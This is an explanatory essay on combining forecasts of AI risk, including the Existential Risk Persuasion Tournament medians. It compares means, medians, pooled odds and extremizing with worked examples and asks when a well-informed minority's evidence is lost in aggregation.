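# Combining AI risk forecasts when a minority may know more than the majority

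## How a group forecast loses what a few people know

Forecast aggregation combines several people's estimates of an uncertain event into one pooled forecast. Economists combine predictions of inflation this way, and safety engineers combine judgments about nuclear plants. Individual errors partly cancel, so a group's average is often closer to the truth than most members' estimates. But an ordinary average gives every member the same weight. If only two of ten members know something important, their forecasts make up a fifth of the average, which loses much of what they know.

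Forecasts about advanced AI often split in a way that raises this worry. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 169 people estimated the chances of nuclear, biological and AI catastrophes and argued about them online, with cash prizes for the most useful arguments. In a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organizers, said that the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. (The median is the middle forecast when all are ranked by size, and "extinction" here includes any fall in world population below 5,000.) *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger,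 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either side.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. The 89 in the XPT had either earned the label in earlier research or placed near the top of later contests at the company Good Judgment, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's biological-risk results with the Forecasting Research Institute. Their record covers questions such as foreign elections and the price of gold, over a year or two. The institute recruited the 80 experts through advertisements and by contacting university departments, research labs and organizations that work on existential risk. Only some of them specialized in AI. Williams cautions that the biology experts were not a representative sample of their field, partly because of where the institute recruited, and it recruited the AI experts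 the same way. Readers discussing the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Selection may also have had the opposite effect. Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and he suspected that some of the most worried experts had decided their time was better spent reducing the risks. So it is hard to treat either median as the view of a whole profession. The two groups have also been about equally accurate so far on the 38 questions with known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

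The institute published both medians and endorsed neither, but people making decisions usually need to do more than report both. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighed the benefits of faster science against the danger that it brings engineered pandemics closer. He estimated that the XPT's domain experts, the participants with specialist knowledge of the subject, gave an annual extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters' figure. In one version of his model, using the experts' numbers, faster science is not worth the risk for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' numbers, only someone who puts an enormous value on the far future would conclude the same. For AI, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high an extinction probability a benevolent planner should tolerate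 in return for faster growth, and includes 0.38% among its illustrative probabilities.

Later in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger advised running such calculations with both numbers and treating any conclusion that changes between them as uncertain. He also warned that the truth might lie outside the range. That seems right for a research paper, but a funder who has to divide a budget this year will still act as if some probability were correct, even if nobody writes it down.

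### Scoring and comparing probabilities

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a statement that will turn out true or false. One outcome rarely refutes a forecast, because events with a 5% chance still happen about one time in twenty. Checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, therefore takes many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance on two hundred occasions, the event should happen on about ten of them. But a forecaster who gives the long-run average every time can be perfectly calibrated without identifying which cases are dangerous.

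The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. Suppose one person says 60%, another says 5%, and the event happens. The scores are

(0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 and (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025.

If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.36 and 0.0025. (Some papers add the same squared gap for the "no" side, which doubles every score.) Under this rule, forecasters have no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q should expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p.

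The Brier score helps very little with the XPT's headline question. If humanity does not survive to 2100, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If it does, a 3% forecast of extinction scores 0.0009 and a 0.38% forecast scores about 0.00001, a difference much smaller than the effect of luck on a single ordinary question.

Log odds give a better sense of how far apart such small numbers are. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that (here, the natural logarithm). A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 3% has −3.48 and 0.38% has −5.57. The two XPT medians are less than three percentage points apart, but their log odds differ by 2.09, which means that the experts' odds are about eight times the superforecasters'. By comparison, the log odds of 50% and 60%, which are ten percentage points apart, differ by only 0.41. Which scale to use depends on the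 purpose. Karger pointed out that ratios matter when someone multiplies a probability by the harm a disaster would do, while percentage points matter when someone wants to bring a risk below a fixed ceiling, such as 5%.

### What makes a minority informed

Theorists usually begin with a panel whose members share a prior, the probability they would all give based on the public evidence alone. Each member then sees some private evidence and updates. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) uses this set-up to compare two people combining the forecasts. One sees only the forecasts, while the other also knows what every member observed and how those observations relate to the truth. The gap in accuracy between them is what the first person loses by seeing only the forecasts.

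An informed minority is the few panel members who hold relevant evidence that the others lack. If they shared that evidence and the others reasoned well, the others would move towards their forecast. An informed minority need not turn out to be right. Even if its members are well calibrated, events they give a 60% chance will fail to happen four times in ten.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with the ideas were also the least concerned. This correlation does not by itself show that knowing more made experts more concerned, because people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers.

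*Collective intelligence in science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) uses a small calculation to show how much information a group forecast can lose. Suppose there are three rival hypotheses, H, A and B, each with a prior probability of one third, and H is true. One expert has ruled out A, another has ruled out B, and everyone else knows only the prior. The expert who has ruled out A gives H a probability of (1/3)/(2/3), or one half. The expert who has ruled out B also gives H one half, and everyone else gives it one third. Together, the two experts' evidence rules out everything but H, so the correct pooled forecast is 100%. But no average of the panel's forecasts can exceed 50%, because nobody gave H a higher probability than that.

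Suppose instead that both experts had ruled out A. Each would still have said one half, and that would have been correct. Letting the experts see each other's numbers and revise does not solve this problem, because each has to guess how much the other's evidence overlaps with their own. Osipov and Osipov calculate that the panel could settle at 100% or at 50%, depending on that guess, and that it settles at about 69% if the experts treat every degree of overlap as equally likely.

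A confident minority can produce the same split without knowing anything extra, by reading too much into evidence that everyone has. Karger and colleagues suspect something like this in the XPT, where the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They suggest that people look for confirmation of their views more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due in their lifetime. That is plausible, but someone with a sound argument about the distant future and no special knowledge of next year would produce the same pattern.

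A minority can also see the same evidence as the majority but start from a different prior. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up to the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Karger thought much of the gap came from long-run expectations and general views about how fragile the world is. If he is right, sharing more evidence would do little to narrow it, and there may be no hidden fact for a pooling method to recover. The theorists' standard set-up rules this case out because it assumes a shared prior.

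Some forecasters may gain if the published number comes out high or low. A company might want regulators to think a dangerous capability is far off, or investors to think an impressive one is close. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, warn that on controversial topics a respondent may answer dishonestly to help a favored option win. This problem is worse than usual with AI because staff at the leading labs often have both the best private evidence and the largest financial interest.

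### Why the forecasts cannot settle it

Any of these groups could produce two high forecasts and eight low ones. Prelec and colleagues prove that, in general, even a careful analysis of the forecasts, or of how sure people are, cannot tell the groups apart. Their proof uses two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (no, Harrisburg is) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (yes). In their model, each respondent starts from a shared prior, receives one private clue, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

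For Philadelphia, the prior favors "yes" by 7 to 5. A clue pointing to "yes" would reach 20 people in 21 if "yes" were true, and it still reaches two thirds of them when "yes" is false, as it is here. For Columbia, the prior favors "no" by 2 to 1. The "yes" clue reaches two thirds of people because "yes" is true, and would reach only a sixth if it were false. By Bayes' rule, both questions produce the same reports: two thirds of the panel say "yes" and are 67% sure, and one third say "no" and are 83% sure. The majority is wrong about Philadelphia and right about Columbia. A method that uses only votes and confidence must return the same answer for both, so it gets one of them wrong even when respondents reason flawlessly. Confidence was no more helpful when Prelec and colleagues put the Philadelphia question to real people, because those who voted "yes" and those who voted "no" were about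 equally confident.

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) describes the same obstacle in terms of weights. A forecast mixes what its author alone knows with what everybody knows, so giving the forecast more weight gives more weight to both. In the worst case, according to *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025), combining the forecasts beats picking one panel member at random by no more than a constant factor, though few real panels need resemble that case. To get around this limit, the paper proposes asking the experts for something besides their forecasts.

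### Ten people and two stories

Suppose ten people forecast the probability that AI will pass a stated capability threshold by a stated date. Eight say 5% and two say 60%. The organizer also asks each of them for a meta-prediction, a forecast of what the others will say. In this case, each person predicts the average of the other nine forecasts.

| Members | Own forecast | Expected average of the others | Actual average of the others |
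|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 5% | 6% | 17.2% |
| Two | 60% | 15% | 11.1% |

The eight expect almost everyone to agree with them and don't know that two colleagues forecast 60%. The two know they are outnumbered but still slightly overestimate other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues found an error in the same direction in the XPT, where strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

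A real panel can answer this kind of question. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to estimate how likely digital minds are by 2040 and then to predict their own group's median answer. The experts from philosophy, science and social science predicted 33.2% on average, and the actual median was 35%.

In one version of the ten-person panel, the two people who say about 60% have seen the same test results from an unreleased AI system that comes close to the threshold. The results are sound, and the other eight know only what is public. Anyone who saw the results and thought them through would also say about 60%.

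In the other version, the two have also seen striking test results that they believe nobody else on the panel knows about. But the test questions had leaked into the system's training data, so it had in effect practiced on the answers, and the high score means very little. Anyone who checked would go back to 5%, but the two have not checked. They are as sincere as in the first version, have the same reasons for expecting the others to disagree, and write down 60% and 15%.

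## Averages, medians and pooled odds

The simplest ways to combine a panel's forecasts use only the forecasts. The mean is their sum divided by their number. For the ten-person panel, with eight forecasts of 5% and two of 60%, it is (8 × 5% + 2 × 60%)/10, or 16%. With an even number of members, the median is the midpoint of the middle two forecasts. Both are 5% here, so the median is 5%.

A trimmed mean drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end of this panel gives 11.9%. Dropping two from each end removes both dissenters and lowers the result to 5%.

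The geometric mean of odds, or pooled odds for short, starts from the odds p/(1 − p) instead of the probabilities. It multiplies the n members' odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability. (Averaging the log odds comes to the same thing.) A forecast of 5% has odds of 1/19 and a forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5, so the panel's pooled odds are

((1/19)⁸ × 1.5²)^(1/10) ≈ 0.103,

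which corresponds to a probability of 0.103/1.103, or 9.3%.

The differences between the methods become clearer if the two dissenters change their forecasts while the other eight stay at 5%.

| The two dissenters say | Mean | Median | Pooled odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 5% | 9.3% |
| 99% | 23.8% | 5% | 19.2% |
| 0.01% | 4.0% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 0.0001% | 4.0% | 5% | 0.6% |

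Two people out of ten cannot move this median, whatever they know. That is a serious loss if they have seen sound test results, but useful if the results are unreliable because the test questions leaked. The mean moves a lot when the two dissenters give high forecasts but hardly at all when they give low ones. Forecasts of one in ten thousand and one in a million both give a mean of 4.0%. An informed minority with good evidence that a risk is far smaller than everyone thinks would therefore have little effect on the mean, but much more on the pooled odds.

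### Why averaging works

The mean has a guarantee that holds whatever happens. Call the forecasts x₁ to xₙ, their mean x̄ and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Then

(x̄ − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

Each member's error, xᵢ − y, equals (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − y), where x̄ is the panel's mean forecast. When we square this sum and average it over the panel, the cross term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The mean forecast's Brier score therefore equals the average member's Brier score minus the variance of the forecasts, which measures how much the panel disagrees. So the mean always scores at least as well as the average member, and its advantage grows with disagreement.

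In the ten-person panel, if the event happens, the average member scores 0.754 and the mean forecast scores 0.7056. If it does not, the scores are 0.074 and 0.0256. In both cases the mean is better by 0.0484, which is the variance of the panel's forecasts. But beating the average member is a low standard when a few members know much more than the rest. If the event happens, each of the two dissenters scores 0.16, far better than the mean.

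The median has no such guarantee. If the event happens, its score is 0.9025, which is worse than the average member's score. In practice, the median still often does well. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT's medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants on the questions with known outcomes.

The mean's guarantee also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so confident mistakes count much more heavily than under the Brier score. The pooled odds have the matching guarantee under the logarithmic score. For the ten-person panel, they score 0.126 better than the average member whether or not the event happens. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score and the pooled odds. Anyone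 who would round both numbers to zero loses little by using the Brier score and the mean.

Simple averages also typically outperformed more sophisticated methods in the earlier research that Peker (2022) reviews in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*. In theory, an organizer could choose weights that make the members' errors cancel perfectly, but the right weights depend on how those errors are correlated, which organizers seldom know without a long record of similar forecasts.

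### The shared-information problem

Errors cancel only if they differ from person to person. Peker sets out a model, due to the researchers Palley and Soll, of what happens when they do not. Let θ (theta) be the true probability of the event and s the estimate that the shared evidence supports, including everyone's common prior. Each member i also has a private estimate tᵢ, which is noisy but right on average. A member who reasons by Bayes' rule reports

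xᵢ = (1 − w)s + wtᵢ,

where w is the weight on private evidence. As the panel grows, the noise in the private estimates averages out and the mean of the forecasts tends to

(1 − w)s + wθ.

Averaging doesn't remove the shared estimate s, because every member's forecast includes it. The mean ends up wrong by (1 − w)(s − θ), and asking more people doesn't reduce this error. With s = 5%, θ = 60% and w = 0.2, the mean settles at 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%.

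Suppose an AI system completes a certain task 60% of the time. Everyone on the panel has read about the same 40 attempts, only two of which succeeded, because the set-up had a fault that nobody has noticed. Each member has also watched ten attempts that no one else saw, and typically six of those succeeded. A typical member therefore knows of eight successes in 50 attempts and reasonably estimates 16%. Someone who could see all the attempts would count the 40 shared ones only once. With ten typical members, that gives 62 successes in 140 attempts, or 44%. With a hundred, it gives 602 in 1,040, or 58%, and the faulty test has little effect. The members' average stays at about 16% however many members there are, because every estimate includes the same 40 attempts.

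Switching to another average would not help. Even a member who saw ten successes out of ten would say only 12/50, or 24%, so the median, the trimmed mean and the pooled odds cannot exceed 24%. In the ten-person example, where the mean is also 16%, the organizer can at least see from the split that somebody may know something. Here everyone knows a little and gives roughly the same badly wrong answer, so the agreement could reassure the organizer.

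Averaging forecasts doesn't remove errors that come from evidence all the panelists rely on, however large the panel. This is called the shared-information problem. It seems likely to affect AI forecasts, since most panelists read the same benchmark results and few well-known reports. Palley and Soll's correction, pivoting, requires meta-predictions as well as forecasts.

### Very small probabilities

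If every forecast lies between 10% and 90%, the mean and the pooled odds are usually within about three percentage points of each other. The choice between them matters far more for the XPT's forecasts of human extinction. Even excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, a nearly 400,000-fold difference.

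Converted into a constant yearly risk, the 156 remaining answers have a mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and pooled odds equivalent to 0.0055%. Reporting the mean instead of the pooled odds would therefore make the headline estimate about 22 times higher, even though the forecasts are the same. A long tail of very small answers pulls the pooled odds below the median, whereas in the ten-person panel they were above it.

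A single forecast of zero makes the pooled odds zero, even if everyone else says 50%. Analysts can drop such forecasts or replace them with a very small number, but if they replace them, the result depends on the number they choose. Replacing the XPT's seven zeros with one in a trillion instead of one in a million would cut the pooled odds by about 45%. The people who wrote zero probably meant "practically impossible", but analysts can't tell from their answers which small number they had in mind.

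The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians of 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters who answered the question and 3% for the 29 AI experts. That choice makes sense for these data because a zero counts only as a low answer, so nobody has to replace it. Medians also limit the effect of careless answers, and there seem to have been some, since one participant recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. But a median doesn't show how far apart the answers are, and it depends heavily on who is in the group. The median of all the XPT's nonzero answers, from superforecasters and every kind of expert combined, is about 1%.

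A median also does not help if most people have trouble with small numbers. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the organizers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording and one in 15 million with another.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers showed almost the same gap between median and mean as the ten-person panel. Michael Dickens (2025) reports in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* that the median probability of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Another question asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI. This should be no more likely, since it is one way the first outcome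 could happen, yet Dickens notes that its median was 10% and its mean 19.4%. A figure quoted as "what AI researchers think" therefore depends on the question's wording and the choice of median or mean, as well as on the survey.

### The mean against pooled odds

Forecasters disagree about which average to use by default. Those who favor pooled odds worry that other methods lose information in extreme forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 0.1%. The mean is about 5%, and pooling the odds gives 1.0%. If the insider has much stronger evidence and says 0.01% instead, the mean is still about 5%, but the pooled forecast falls to 0.3%.

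A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay in favor of the mean, used a simulation to make a more careful case for pooled odds. In it, a probability starts at 50% and moves up and down as news arrives. Each simulated expert looks at it once, at a random moment, and reports it. Whoever looks last knows everything the others know and more, but nobody can tell who that is. Experts who look later have usually seen the probability move further from 50%, so the more extreme forecasts tend to be better informed. Pooled odds give those forecasts more influence, and they beat the mean across a wide range of settings. After some resistance, the essayist accepted that the reasons for this result were compelling.

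Pooled odds also did best on real forecasts. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the mean had an average Brier score of 0.138, the median 0.134 and the pooled odds 0.130. The advantage is small, but it held under the logarithmic score too. However, the forecasts ran only from 1% to 99%, so the comparison provides very little evidence about how to combine 3% with one in a million.

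When forecasters agree on how much new evidence should change the odds, pooling their odds also gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose the ten people all learn something that they agree makes the event's odds four times higher. The eight move from 5% to 17.4% and the two from 60% to 85.7%. Pooling their new odds gives 29%, and so does multiplying the old pooled odds by four. The order does matter for the mean, since the average of the ten new forecasts is 31%, but updating the old average of 16% gives 43%.

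The inconsistency came from giving everyone the same weight before and after receiving evidence about who was right. The two dissenters thought the event likely, so they had more reason to expect evidence in its favor, and they deserve more trust now that it has arrived. If the organizer raises their weight by Bayes' rule, the new weighted mean is also 43%.

That reply relies on a view of panels that *Average probabilities, not log odds* states explicitly. If one member has taken all the available evidence into account, the others add nothing useful, and the organizer doesn't know which member is which, then the mean is the correct answer. In the ten-person panel, there is a 20% chance that the right forecast is 60% and an 80% chance that it is 5%, so the mean is 16%. This seems to describe some disputes about AI fairly well, where people start from incompatible pictures of how the technology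 will develop and at most one picture can be roughly right. It fits much less well when each person has a different part of the relevant evidence.

The essay also challenges the idea that extreme forecasts contain the most information. One expert gives every possible sequence of the next 20 coin flips the same probability, about one in a million. Another gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert claims to know something remarkable, even though 10% is the less extreme forecast. For that sequence, the mean of the two forecasts is 5% and the pooled odds give 0.03%. How much information a forecast contains depends on how far it has moved from the prior, and the simulation favored pooled odds partly because its prior was 50%. Many people's starting point for an AI catastrophe is far lower. If an expert moves from 0.1% to 20%, pooling the odds with a few colleagues' tiny forecasts would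 cancel most of that large change.

The mean is also safer against bad forecasts. One member of a panel of ten can move the mean by at most ten percentage points, but can push the probability from pooled odds as close to 0% or 100% as they like. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and two advisers put its probability at 10% and 0.1%. The expected loss is about $50 billion using the mean and $10 billion using pooled odds. If the second adviser says one in a billion instead, the mean still gives about $50 billion, but pooled odds give about $10 million. A government that followed the pooled odds would stop worrying because one adviser had become more confident, even though the other still saw a 10% chance of catastrophe. This makes pooled odds look like a poor choice for decisions about preventing disasters.

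But the mean can fail just as badly. Another reader of the essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth who says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket well worth buying, while the pooled odds are about one in 20 million. A further reply applied the same numbers to whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. In this case the mean is a much better forecast than the pooled odds, though still too low.

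Neither average takes the prior into account, even though the right answer can depend on it. Suppose two experts start from a prior of 50%, find independent evidence against an event, and each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so together they divide the odds by nine, and the combined forecast should be 10%. If they had instead started from a prior of 10% and each risen to 25% on independent evidence, the combined forecast should be 50%. The mean and the pooled odds both give 25% in either case.

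## Extremizing the pooled forecast

No average can turn two experts' forecasts of 25% into the 10% that their independent evidence supports when they both start from 50%. Extremizing can, because it moves a pooled forecast p closer to 0 or 1 with the formula

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is the extremizing factor. The formula raises the odds to the power a, which is the same as multiplying the log odds by a. With a factor of 2, the experts' odds of 1/3 become 1/9, or 10%. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor between 0 and 1 pulls the forecast towards 50%.

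| Pooled forecast | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.4% |
| 16% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 0.54% | 0.017% |
| 0.38% | 0.024% | 0.00009% |

Extremizing leaves a forecast of exactly 50% unchanged, whatever the factor. In Prelec and colleagues' model of the Philadelphia and Columbia questions, the mean probability of "yes" is 50% for both, so extremizing it would not settle either question. Extremizing also keeps forecasts in the same order, so it doesn't help an organizer who only wants to know which of several risks is largest.

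### Why averages are too cautious

In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing, one of which is random error. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two forecasters misjudge it by equal amounts in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, so that one says 98.8% and the other 80.9%. Their mean is 89.9%, which is too low because a probability can fall much further below 95% than it can rise above it. Multiplying the log odds of the mean by about 1.35 would restore the 95%, but so would averaging the forecasters' log odds instead of their probabilities. This kind of error is therefore not a reason to extremize a forecast that was already pooled by averaging log odds.

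The other reason to extremize is missing information, which affects both kinds of average. As *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) summarizes it, forecasters should allow for useful evidence that others have and they lack. Averaging preserves this caution, even though the group as a whole is missing much less than any one member.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip come up heads. Each should put the probability that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they watched separate flips, it should be 4/5, which is what a factor of 2 gives. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the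 organizer can't choose the factor without knowing how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

The statisticians Ranjan and Gneiting proved a general version in 2010: when calibrated forecasters disagree, the average of their forecasts is not calibrated but under-confident. The mechanism is easiest to see by comparing variances. Suppose that every member is calibrated, that a share μ of the events happen, and that the panel's mean forecast x̄ has variance V from one question to the next. Let D be the variance of the members' forecasts on a single question, averaged over all the questions, so that D measures disagreement. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance. Averaging over the members, x̄ has a covariance of V + D with the outcome, and the straight line that best predicts the outcome from x̄ is

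μ + (1 + D/V)(x̄ − μ).

Unless the members always agree, D is above zero and the multiplier is above 1, so the mean is too close to the base rate, μ. For the two coin-watchers with separate flips, the multiplier is 1.5. This correction moves the forecast away from μ, while the usual formula moves it away from 50%. They move the forecast in the same direction only when the mean is above both μ and 50% or below both.

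### Evidence from geopolitical forecasts

Most of the evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Its volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. They could revise their forecasts until a question closed, typically after two or three months.

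Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Their method multiplies the panel's average log odds by a single factor fitted to past questions. An online essay, *Aggregating forecasts*, reports that the method had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and two more elaborate methods, even though the forecasts did not follow the distribution it assumes. The estimate of the best factor ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9. At the ends of that range, a pooled forecast of 16% would become 12.7% or 0.15%.

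Baron and colleagues asked over 2,000 people about international events such as elections. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) reports that the best extremizing factor was about 2.5 for crowds that included expert forecasters, who tended to be under-confident. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project used smaller factors in its last season, 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters, which it had fitted to the three earlier seasons. The factors may have been smaller partly because team members could share information.

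On that season's 136 questions, a full algorithm that extremized, weighted the forecasters and dropped old forecasts was only slightly more accurate than the simple mean. Choosing the forecasters mattered more. The simple mean of the superforecasters had a Brier score 15% lower than that of the full algorithm applied to the ordinary teams, which had three times as many members.

One recent result supports extremizing less than it appears to. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, reanalyzed 303 of the project's questions, with forecasts by 9,480 people. A weighted average extremized by a factor of 1.5 had an AUC of 0.985, beating several statistical models. AUC measures how reliably a method gives higher forecasts to events that happen than to events that don't. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, which extremizing doesn't change, so the average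 would have scored 0.985 without it.

Martinie and colleagues tried the factor of 2.5 on a different kind of question, true-or-false statements from school science. Each of 459 online participants judged 100 of the 500 statements. Extremizing the simple average improved its score by 0.4 points out of 100, equivalent to 0.004 on the Brier scale. Extremizing the individual forecasts made their scores 4 points worse on average. This fits the idea that averaging creates much of the underconfidence that extremizing removes. The small gain for the average also suggests that a factor from one tournament may do very little for another crowd.

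### What happens to the informed minority

In the ten-person panel, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 turns the mean of 16% into a forecast of 1.6%. The two dissenters had raised the mean from 5%, yet the extremized forecast is lower than any member's. Even if both dissenters were certain the event would happen, the mean would be 24% and the extremized forecast 5.3%.

If the dissenters have seen sound test results and the right probability is 60%, extremizing raises the expected Brier score from 0.43 to 0.58, which is worse than the score from ignoring the dissenters and forecasting 5%. If the test questions leaked and the right probability is 5%, extremizing lowers the expected score from 0.060 to 0.049. An organizer who thought the two cases equally likely would therefore expect extremizing to worsen the score far more in the first case than it improves it in the second.

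When the results were sound, no factor above 1 could have helped, because the mean was below 50% and needed to move above it. Turning 16% into 60% takes a factor of about −0.24. In Satopää and colleagues' model of overlapping information, the ideal factor for a given set of forecasts can be any number, positive or negative. They prove that extremizing slightly is still more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters hold different amounts of information. That is a good reason to extremize across hundreds of ordinary questions, but a much weaker one on a single question where the organizer already suspects that a few people know more.

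Extremizing has a larger proportional effect on small risks. For the XPT's AI experts, a factor of 2.5 reduces a 3% chance of extinction to 0.017%, or about one in 6,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% falls to about one in 1.1 million. Extremizing therefore raises the ratio of the experts' odds to the superforecasters' odds from about eight to nearly 190. For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, lowering the probability from 3% to 0.017% cuts the expected loss from $30 billion to about $170 million.

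The Brier score is nearly the same for a forecast of 3% as for one of 0.017%, so even a large and consistent gain in a tournament scored this way is almost no evidence about whether the same extremizing factor is safe for very small probabilities.

### Which premises hold for AI risk

The argument for extremizing an AI forecast needs three premises:

1. The panel's evidence is spread out, so that its members would be more certain if they combined it.
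2. The average leans the right way.
3. The neutral point, from which the average leans, is 50%.

AI forecasters probably share more of their evidence than their number suggests. Satopää and colleagues conclude that the right amount of extremizing grows with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and shrinks when they collaborate, share sources or face a hard problem. The XPT's participants argued with one another for four months about a very hard problem, and much of what they knew about AI was public. A large extremizing factor would be easier to justify for staff at different AI labs who had each seen different unreleased results. They might also be unable to disclose those results, so pooling their forecasts could be the only way to use that information.

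For short-run questions about AI, an organizer can check how often the panel's past averages fell on the right side of 50%. The record has to come from similar questions, since a panel that predicts next year's benchmark scores well may do badly at predicting whether a new kind of system will appear. No such record exists for extinction. Nearly everyone puts its probability below 50%, but some of them may have found evidence for it. Someone who would have said 0.01% before studying AI, and now says 3%, has found a great deal of such evidence. Extremizing from 50% treats that person's forecast as strong evidence against extinction.

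That is why 50% is the hardest premise to defend here. Satopää and colleagues describe the choice of event, which gives their model a prior of 50%, as its one substantive assumption, and they chose it because it seemed as uninformative as possible. But an uninformative prior depends on how the organizer divides up the possibilities. Suppose a panel gives a probability of one third each to AI passing some threshold before 2030, in the 2030s, and later or never. Extremizing each probability separately by a factor of 2.5 lowers it to 15%, so the three exhaustive answers add up to 45% instead of 100%.

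Extremizing can also create false certainty about dates. If a panel gives a 30% chance that the threshold is reached by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 70% by 2032, the same factor changes these to 11%, 50% and 89%. The median date stays at 2030, but the panel now appears far more certain about the timing. The extra certainty would be reasonable if each member had separate evidence about the date, but not if they had all extrapolated from the same graph.

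### Moving away from a base rate

A better-founded version moves the average away from whatever the forecasters believed before they saw their separate evidence. Satopää and Ungar (2015) proposed extremizing away from the average outcome, and a later paper, *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, describes a move directly away from a prior probability as the more precise meaning of the term. In log odds, the rule is

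prior + d × (average − prior),

where d is the factor. If the prior is 50%, its log odds are zero and the rule reduces to the usual formula. Two experts who have both risen from 10% to 25% on independent evidence should end up at 50%, and the rule gives 50% when d is 2. Ordinary extremizing with the same factor gives 10%, so it throws away everything they learned.

Neyman and Roughgarden make a theoretical case for this approach without assuming any particular pattern of overlap. They apply the rule to the plain mean and measure its worst-case performance against how much someone with all the experts' evidence could reduce the prior's expected squared error. With five experts, the mean guarantees 33.6% of that reduction, and extremizing it away from a known prior guarantees 41.2%. No method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 36%.

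The factor that gives this guarantee is about 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the panel grows. For ten experts, it is a compromise between 10, which can be the right factor when their evidence is fully independent, and 1, which is right when they have all seen the same evidence.

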